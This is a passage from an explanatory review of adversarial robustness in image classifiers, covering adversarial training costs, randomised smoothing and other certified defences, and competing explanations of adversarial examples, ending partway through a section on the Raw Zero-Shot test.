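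An average over several norms can hide such a weakness. If a network keeps 70 per cent accuracy against L∞ attacks, 60 per cent against L2 attacks and 20 per cent against a third kind, the average is 50 per cent, but an attacker who can choose the norm for each image will leave it with 20 per cent at most. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks. The figure needs confirmation because it comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher, but earlier work that Talluri reviews is consistent with it. MultiRobustBench tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and under the worst attack the networks did worse than random guessing. This is a severe standard, since only one of the 180 attacks has to succeed.

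The network's design can help a little. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet networks against L∞ attacks and changed only how the first layers read the image. Modern designs often cut the image into separate patches at the start. Replacing that step with a few ordinary convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, also made the networks more robust to L1 and L2 attacks that they had not met in training. (The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.)

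### Computing cost and larger images

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step with the usual ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Larger networks and datasets multiply the total. Bartoldson's team trained its record network on 500 million images, counting repeats, which took more than 10²¹ operations. Wu and colleagues trained their best transformer on about as many images, which at their reported speed takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

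Some methods need less computation, but the networks they train lack much of the robustness gained since 2017. Three leaderboard entries that focus on fast training have robust accuracies of 43 to 45 per cent, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' network.

Adversarial training takes even more computation on ImageNet, whose images have about 50 times as many pixels at the usual size. RobustBench gives the attacker half the perturbation budget it allows on CIFAR-10, yet the average robust accuracy in Bunzel's table is almost 7 points lower on ImageNet. Part of the difference must come from the number of classes, because an untargeted attack has more wrong answers to choose from. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and budget as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66 per cent for CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71 per cent for CIFAR-10.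 Wu and colleagues report 44.07 per cent on CIFAR-100 for their transformer, which is close to the robust accuracy reached on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

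## Randomised smoothing: a proof that small changes cannot alter the answer

More than thirty published defences failed against better attacks, but no later attack can invalidate a certified defence, because its guarantee is proven. Randomised smoothing is a widely used way to obtain such a proof for a large image classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the network's most common answer.

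### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, which they call the base classifier. To classify an image x, they make many copies of it and add Gaussian noise to each, so that every colour value moves by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f gives most often:

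g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this kind of classifier, but they understated its robustness. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote can justify. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation δ with an L2 norm below

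R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a bell curve below which a given share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. 90 per cent of the curve lies below +1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90 per cent of the copies "cat" and 10 per cent "dog", R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.64 can then change the smoothed classifier's answer from "cat".

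The theorem holds for any f, so the network can be of any size or design. This is why smoothing worked on ImageNet in 2019, when no other certified defence did.

### Why a small shift cannot move the vote far

When an attacker adds δ to the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The copies have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the direction of δ, so a shift of 0.3 is only 0.6 standard deviations. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, and f gives the same answers wherever they overlap.

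Cohen and colleagues worked out how many votes "cat" could lose by finding the worst base classifier that fits the original vote. In the example, f gives some other answer for 10 per cent of the copies around x. "Cat" loses the most votes if those copies lie as far as possible in the direction of δ, because the shift adds the most copies there. The worst f therefore has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from x. After a shift of 0.3, the boundary is 0.34 away, or 0.68 standard deviations, and "cat" gets 75 per cent of the vote. In general, its share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations back into a share.

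| L2 norm of the shift | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share for "cat" | 90% | 75% | 61% | 50% | 45% |

Any other base classifier with the same original vote does at least as well. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with that vote would change its answer, so the vote alone cannot justify a larger radius. A particular network may still withstand larger changes.

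Smoothing relies on the fact that a network can tolerate much larger random noise than worst-case perturbations. For a 224 by 224 image, noise with a σ of 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius in the example. A network can learn to classify images under noise of that size, and the vote then protects against a much smaller change in the worst direction.

### The cap set by sampling

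Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then count how often the network picks that class on another 100,000. From this count they calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. They assume that all the remaining probability belongs to one other class, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If the network classifies 90,000 copies as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897, and using it instead of 0.9 reduces the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63.

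The simplified procedure abstains if the lower bound is not above one half, so it can miss a valid certificate. For example, if "cat" has 45 per cent of the vote and no other class has more than 5 per cent, the procedure abstains even though the full formula gives a radius of 0.38.

Sampling matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose all 100,000 copies vote "cat". The network might give that answer for every possible copy, which would make the true radius infinite, but the sample cannot rule out rare exceptions. The lower bound p is the value at which a unanimous vote would happen once in a thousand trials:

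p to the power 100,000 = 0.001, so p ≈ 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹ of this probability is about 3.81, so with a σ of 0.5 the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.9. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 2.2. Certifying a much larger radius requires more noise, which also hides more of the picture.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Within an L2 radius of 1, an attacker can change about 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

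An ordinary network does badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier, a ResNet-50, on images with added noise. The table shows its results and those of later smoothing methods.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best other method before the diffusion denoiser | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
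| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser and specially trained classifier (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 2019 classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67 per cent at the noise level used for radius 0.5, and 44 per cent at the level used for radius 3. (The 2019 paper lists a σ of 0.5 for radius 2, but this must be an error, because the cap at that noise level is 1.9.)

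In 2020 Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which works with a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. A second network removes the noise from each copy before it reaches the classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. But their denoisers were not very good, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33 per cent.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such models learn to remove Gaussian noise, which is what smoothing adds. They matched σ to the corresponding noise level in the diffusion model, removed all the noise from each copy in one pass and gave the result to an ordinary classifier with 88.6 per cent accuracy. A single pass was faster and more accurate than many small steps, perhaps because each extra step adds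 a little new noise and can destroy information about the original.

At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 14 points higher than for any earlier certified defence, and the team trained no new networks. Some of the gain may come from extra training data, which the earlier methods in their comparison did not use. At radius 3, however, certified accuracy was 10 points below the best earlier result.

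Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, attribute part of this weakness to the denoiser. When it misestimates the noise, it gives the classifier an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. They used a search similar to PGD to find noise that led to especially misleading images, and trained the classifier on those images. This produced the highest figures in the table, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so chance alone could explain the difference between 74 and 71.1 per cent. The gains at larger radii are clearer. When they reran the 2022 method with a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, certified accuracy was 68 per cent at radius 0.5 and 22 per cent at radius 3.

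Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. They report certified accuracy 5.3 per cent higher on average than the 2022 method's, and up to 11.6 per cent higher at larger radii, with 85 times less computation.

### Bounding every layer instead

Formal verification, which needs no noise or voting, starts with the range of values the attacker may give each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range each output can take. If the correct class has the highest score throughout those ranges, no permitted perturbation can change the answer.

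Simple ranges can be too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose an input x can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. One unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the score is their sum minus 0.85. The true score is always 0.15. But each unit's output ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so adding the ranges gives a score between −0.05 and 0.35, and the verifier cannot prove that the score is positive. If the verifier splits the problem at x = 0.5, the range in each half is 0.05 to 0.25, which proves that the score is always positive.

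This splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines it with bounds that track how values depend on the input. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Tools earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong result. The benchmarks included versions of VGG16 and a vision transformer, though the tools could not necessarily verify every case. As of 2019, exact verifiers had handled only networks with up to about 100,000 internal values.

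Designers can also build a network whose output changes are easy to bound. Its Lipschitz constant K limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, and the score is 0.8, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.8/K can change the answer. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on K, but it can be far too high. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024 and a guaranteed radius below 0.001, even if no real perturbation grows that much.

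In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1. They used orthogonal matrices, which can rotate a vector but never change its length, and shifted parts of the image data sideways instead of applying the usual filters. They avoided the transformer's attention mechanism because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Most earlier networks of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters, while LipNeXt has up to 2 billion.

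On ImageNet, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent at radius 1, 8 points better than earlier Lipschitz networks but below even the 37 per cent that smoothing achieved in 2019. Its clean accuracy at that setting was 41.0 per cent. A version trained for a radius of 0.14 reached 41.2 per cent certified accuracy and 57.0 per cent clean accuracy. Unlike smoothing, however, LipNeXt needs only one forward pass per certificate, and its guarantee does not depend on a random sample.

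### Computing cost and abstention

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. Denoising can add much more time. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for a single image with a method that removes the noise in many steps.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replaced the thousands of forward passes with a formula that estimates how noise changes the network's output. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and say that the formal guarantee still holds. But the formula treats most of the network as linear near the image. The votes come from the resulting estimate, so the confidence bound does not cover errors in that estimate.

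Answering without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, but it abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. The abstention rate fell to 4 per cent with 1,000 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can leave the correct class with barely more than half the vote. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same, but a small sample cannot confirm it.

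### Changes outside the certified radius

An L2 certificate gives poor protection against attacks that change every value slightly. Changing each of d values by ε produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε√d, so a radius of R guarantees an L∞ budget of only R/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is 388, so even a radius of 3 covers less than 2 colour levels, under half the usual ImageNet budget of 4. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8 levels requires an L2 radius of 1.74. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of only 1, while the best uncertified robust accuracy at 8 levels is about 74 per cent.

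Higher resolution does not necessarily weaken the L∞ guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of an image remain recognisable under more noise. If each pixel becomes a block of four, averaging each block halves the noise, so σ and the L2 radius can both double. √d doubles too, so the L∞ guarantee stays the same. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that noise with a different distribution can certify regions of other shapes, but it also notes several negative results for smoothing.

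The L2 guarantee covers some attacks that L∞ training misses. A change to one pixel has an L2 norm of at most √3, or about 1.73, so no one-pixel attack can change the smoothed classifier's answer for an image certified at radius 2. But a large sticker, a rotation or a sideways shift can easily exceed any radius in the table. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes smoothing's guarantee as one against additive perturbations.

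A certificate shows, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that every image within the radius would get the same answer, but it does not show that the answer is right. A classifier that called every image a cat would have an infinite radius around every image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set by counting only correct answers, but a new image has no label to check against.

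## Training on mislabelled images: why adversarial examples exist

Adversarial training and smoothing make networks less sensitive to small perturbations, but they don't explain why ordinary networks are so sensitive. Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting, in which a network learns chance details of its training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that networks learn real patterns that help identify an image's class, some of which are too faint for people to notice and easy for an attacker to change. Their main evidence is a network that learned to classify ordinary photographs from a training set in which every label looked wrong.

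### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average is still positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

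average over images of [ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but fails this second test. In the earlier example with one strong input value and 100 weak ones, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can lower the strong value's average y · f(x) only from 0.9 to 0.3, so the strong value is robust. The same attacker can lower a weak value's average from 0.3 to −0.3 (ignoring a small rescaling), so the weak value is non-robust.

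Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature, and may give a faint one far more weight. Suppose x₁ averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, while x₂ averages only +0.1 and −0.1 but has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, the best classifier multiplies each by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It then adds the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An average cat scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering x₂ by 0.2 reduces the score to −3 and changes the answer to "dog", while lowering x₁ by the same amount reduces it only to 4.8.

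For classes of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training has much the same effect as adding noise to every value. For one attack strength, their formula gives weights of about 0.84 and 0.85. With these weights, lowering x₂ by 0.2 reduces the average cat's score only from 0.92 to 0.75.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real images:

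1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image and use PGD to alter the image until the network gives that class. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5.
3. Label the altered image with the target class, although to a person it still shows the original one.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

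In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every bird "cat". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
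| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 and 11 per cent. The last row is the most surprising because all the training images labelled "cat" showed birds. A network that learned from their visible shapes would call real birds cats and get almost every test image wrong. The network must have learned mainly from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real cats.

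The random version is weaker evidence, because a perturbation towards "cat" may also add faint traces of the features people use to recognise cats. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points. They can't explain the result in the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images. If two networks rely on the same non-robust features, a perturbation that changes those features should fool both.

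### A training set with the faint patterns removed

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only the robust features. They fed a training image, such as a picture of a cat, to an adversarially trained network and recorded the values in its last layer before the output. They then altered an unrelated training image until it produced nearly the same values, and labelled the result "cat". In the altered image, the features that the robust network uses indicate a cat, while any others come from the unrelated image and should not help predict the class.

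They trained a new network on these images without any adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's features.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
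| Ordinary, on the ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the images changed, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. But the new network was much less robust than an adversarially trained one, so the images either still contained non-robust features or had lost some of what makes a network robust.

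### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not every adversarial example contains useful patterns. His attack looks for a perturbation that fools one network but leaves ten others, trained separately on the same task, with the right answer. Writing θ₁ to θ₁₀ for the weights of those ten, it minimises

L(θ, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(θᵢ, x + δ, y).

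The second term penalises patterns that the other networks would also recognise as the target class. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with CIFAR-10 images made by this attack and by ordinary PGD, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the last row of the table, an answer is correct if it is the next class in the list, so the correct answer for a real image of a bird is "cat".

| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
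|---|---|---|
| Success against the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images, next-class labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned from the images' visible content. He concluded that standard PGD finds features, but that many adversarial examples are "bugs", errors specific to one network.

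Nakkiran also built a task in which every useful pattern is obvious. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9 per cent of 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its classification of almost every test image, although the network had still been robust after one pass through the training data. Overfitting caused the vulnerability in this task, as Tanay and Griffin had proposed.

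Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing every bug will still leave a network vulnerable. They also pointed out that the perturbations from which networks learned nothing were the ones that failed to transfer, which supports their explanation of transfer.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that has the same values on all the real data, so every dataset has non-robust features in this formal sense. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is looser than the idea they have in mind. The evidence for useful non-robust features therefore comes from the experiments rather than the definition.

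### Whiskers and noses

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than quirks of a dataset unrelated to the objects in it. They call such features entangled with robust ones.

To check this, they trained networks on perturbed, mislabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, then tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If non-robust features were separate quirks, a network that had learned only those should do no better than chance on the rebuilt images. Networks trained with random labels scored 21 to 23 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent, and 24 to 31 per cent on nine ImageNet groups, where chance is 11 per cent.

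When a fixed rule assigned the wrong labels, accuracy was 22 to 24 per cent on the ImageNet groups but only 11 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10. Even the CIFAR-10 figures give entanglement some support, because robust features point to the wrong class under this rule and should push accuracy below chance. The test assumes that rebuilding an image leaves no useful non-robust features in it, which nobody can check directly. Most of the original accuracy is also gone, so entanglement may explain only some of what these networks learned.

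### High-dimensional geometry and too little data

Several researchers have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable when the input has enough dimensions. Suppose images followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier got 1 per cent of them wrong. Wherever those errors fall, at least half of all images lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of a misclassified image. A typical image is about 55 from the centre, so 2.33 is small by comparison.

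Real photographs don't follow such a simple curve. Geometry may limit robustness, but it doesn't explain why ordinary networks are so much less robust than adversarially trained ones, or why a new network can learn the right classes from perturbations.

Another explanation is that training sets are too small. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, Schmidt and colleagues found a task in 2018 where one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed to train a robust one grows with √d, where d is the number of values in each input. When a classifier learns from one example, its weights are mostly noise. The effects of this noise average out over the values of an ordinary image, but an attacker can change each value in the direction that makes them add up.

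The gains from extra photographs on CIFAR-10 support this account. Ilyas and colleagues see no conflict with their own view, because a network prevented from using non-robust features gets less information from each image and so should need more images. But a shortage of data alone doesn't explain the mislabelled-image experiment either.

### Interference between features in shared directions

A layer with 20 values can represent more than 20 features if it assigns each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works well when few features are active at once. Suppose 40 features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.05. An ordinary image that activates two of them at a strength of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the reading for "dog", but an attacker who activates all 40 at that strength adds 1, as much as a fully active dog feature.

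*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack in very small networks rose in step with the number of features per dimension, but was cautious about extending this to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggested that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

One experiment trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, and generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training led them to pack in fewer. In the one pair of networks compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

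Nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a few features at a time. Its errors were smaller on hardened ResNet-18 networks than on an ordinary one, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that other differences between the networks could explain the smaller errors.

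Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between superposition and robustness. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread among them. Adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust. The number tended to rise on simple tasks with a large network, and to fall on hard tasks or with a small network. Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet result fits the second pattern, so the two studies may not conflict. But less superposition can't be necessary for robustness in general.

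### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise test. They used small linear networks in which they knew every feature's direction. If the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, and w_y and w_t are the directions that the output layer reads for the correct and target classes, the best L2 attack is proportional to

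Wᵀ(w_t − w_y).

The attack therefore changes each input value according to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random perturbations score 0). When the layer had enough dimensions to keep all the classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

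Transfer also depended on the overlaps. When the input values varied independently, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. The share rose to 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence from image classifiers is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and compared the overlaps between classes with the effect of each attack on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 values but 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer narrowed. The overlaps can therefore predict an attack's effect on other classes without explaining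 how vulnerable the network is. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account with the one from 2019. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly those 70. But the weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack's budget was roughly 1 or more, so the attack could easily overwhelm them. The result shows how the two accounts could fit together, but it doesn't show that they do so in real images.

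### What people see in perturbed images

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give an image. They did well above chance on most of the adversarial images tested. They should not have been able to do this if non-robust features meant nothing to people, so the result fits the idea that some of these features are fragments of recognisable patterns. However, people who can predict a machine's mistake would not necessarily make it themselves.

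When Bartoldson and colleagues examined the errors of the record-setting CIFAR-10 network, they found that attacks on hardened networks can also change how people label an image. Under the 2019 account, people and the network should sometimes make the same mistake, because to fool a network that relies on robust features, an attacker has to alter features that people use too.

### Which account predicts what

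In the table, "yes" means that an account predicts the observation and a dash means that it makes no clear prediction.

| Observation | Non-robust features | Geometry | Too little data | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, mislabelled images teach the right classes | Yes | – | – | Explained afterwards |
| Many attacks transfer between networks | Yes | – | – | Yes, if features are arranged alike |
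| Some attacks neither transfer nor teach | – | – | – | Partly, if arrangements differ |
| More training images increase robustness | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Overlaps between classes predict an attack's side effects | – | – | – | Yes |

Gorton and Lewis attribute the result in the first row to perturbations activating interfering combinations of useful features. They proposed this explanation after the result was known, so the result supports it less strongly than if they had predicted it.

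These accounts can all be partly true, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in a large network. The sharpest disagreement is over where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a pattern is non-robust because a small change to the image can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the overlaps in a full-sized image classifier while keeping its training images and accuracy the same. Another explanation, that networks handle unfamiliar classes poorly, led to the Raw Zero-Shot test.

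## Raw Zero-Shot: testing a network on a class it has never seen

Raw Zero-Shot trains a classifier without one of its classes, then studies the soft labels it gives to images of that class. Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas proposed the test in *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences* (2022, first version posted in 2019) to investigate why adversarial examples exist. They reasoned that a network with general features, such as a body shape or a striped pattern, should describe an unfamiliar animal as a consistent mixture of familiar ones. They concluded that networks that do this well are generally harder to attack, but their tables only partly support this.

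### Leaving out one class at a time

Their example is an imaginary classifier trained on bears, zebras and birds but not giant pandas. Its soft labels must sum to one, so it has to divide a panda among those three classes. It might give 0.60 to bear because of the body shape, 0.39 to zebra because of the black and white pattern, and 0.01 to bird. Kotyan and colleagues call this division the Amalgam Proportion. If the network relies on general features, it should divide every panda photograph in much the same way. If it relies on accidental details, it might classify one panda as a bear and the next as a bird.

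The test has four steps:

1. Remove every image of one class from a dataset with N classes.
2. Train a network on the other N − 1 classes in the ordinary way.
3. Give the network only images of the removed class and record its soft labels.
4. Repeat with each class left out in turn, and average the results.

On CIFAR-10, each round trains a network on nine classes and tests it on all 6,000 images of the tenth. These include 5,000 images from the training set and 1,000 from the test set, since the network was not trained on any of them.

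The name comes from zero-shot learning, in which a system has to recognise a class from a description, without any training images of it. One early method describes each class by marking attributes, such as colours and shapes, as present or absent. The system learns to detect these attributes in animals it has training images of. Shown a panda, it might detect "black and white", "furry" and "no stripes", and look up which class fits. Later methods take the description from text. Raw Zero-Shot supplies no description, so the network cannot name the panda and all its answers are wrong. The test examines only the pattern of those answers.

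### Two scores for the pattern

The Davies–Bouldin Metric (DBM) measures how widely the soft labels are spread. If z₁ to zₙ are the soft labels for n images of the removed class, and G is their average, then

DBM = √[ (‖z₁ − G‖² + … + ‖zₙ − G‖²) ÷ n ].

DBM is the root-mean-square distance of the soft labels from their centre. Suppose three classes remain and the network is given two images of pandas. If it outputs (1, 0, 0) for one and (0, 1, 0) for the other, the centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and DBM is 0.71. If it outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0), the centre is the same but DBM is 0.14. A lower score means the network treats the unfamiliar class more consistently.

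With the nine classes that remain in CIFAR-10, the highest possible DBM is 0.94, which a network reaches when its answers are fully confident and spread evenly across all nine. A network that confidently gave one answer for 71 per cent of the images and another for the remaining 29 per cent would score 0.64.

The Amalgam Metric (AM) compares the network with a standard one of the same design, trained on all N classes. The standard network recognises pandas, so Kotyan and colleagues drop its panda score and rescale the others to sum to one. They then add up the soft labels over all the panda images. With H for the total from the network that never saw a panda, and H′ for the total from the standard one,

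AM = ‖H′ − H‖₁ ÷ (N − 1).

For 100 pandas and three remaining classes, H might be (60, 39, 1) and H′ (50, 45, 5). The entries differ by 10, 6 and 4, so the L1 norm of the difference is 20 and AM is 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7. Kotyan and colleagues interpret a low AM as a sign that the network prefers general features. A high AM suggests that it learns special features of a class when it trains on that class.

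Both metrics have weaknesses. A network that confidently classified every panda as a bird would have a perfect DBM of zero. AM ignores differences between images, so one panda labelled (1, 0, 0) and another labelled (0, 1, 0) give the same total as two labelled (0.5, 0.5, 0). AM's baseline is also questionable, because if the standard network gives "panda" a score of 0.98, the baseline division among the other classes comes from rescaling the remaining 0.02.

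### Twelve networks and six defences

Kotyan and colleagues tested twelve networks on three datasets. Two small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing images, had DBM scores of 0.47 and 0.51. Two larger networks, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50, were trained on 100 ImageNet classes merged into ten groups and had DBM scores of 0.56 and 0.55. AM grows with the number of images, so it is not comparable across datasets.

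The other eight networks used CIFAR-10. CapsNet had the best scores, with a DBM of 0.43 and an AM of 97. LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, came second with 0.54 and 116. The remaining six scored from 0.58 to 0.64 on DBM and from 150 to 417 on AM. Deeper networks therefore did not do better on this test. ResNet's AM of 234 means that about 18 per cent of its soft-label total would have to move to other classes to match the baseline.

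In Kyushu University's *Breaking AIs to make them better* (2022), Vargas summarised the hypothesis by saying the networks would be wrong, but "wrong in the same way". The announcement reports that the answers clustered in every case. However, most of the clusters were loose by the scale above.

The team then repeated the test on the CIFAR-10 networks with six defences, including adversarial training and label smoothing. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class slightly less than full confidence and share the rest equally among the other classes. The table shows the average scores for these two defences.

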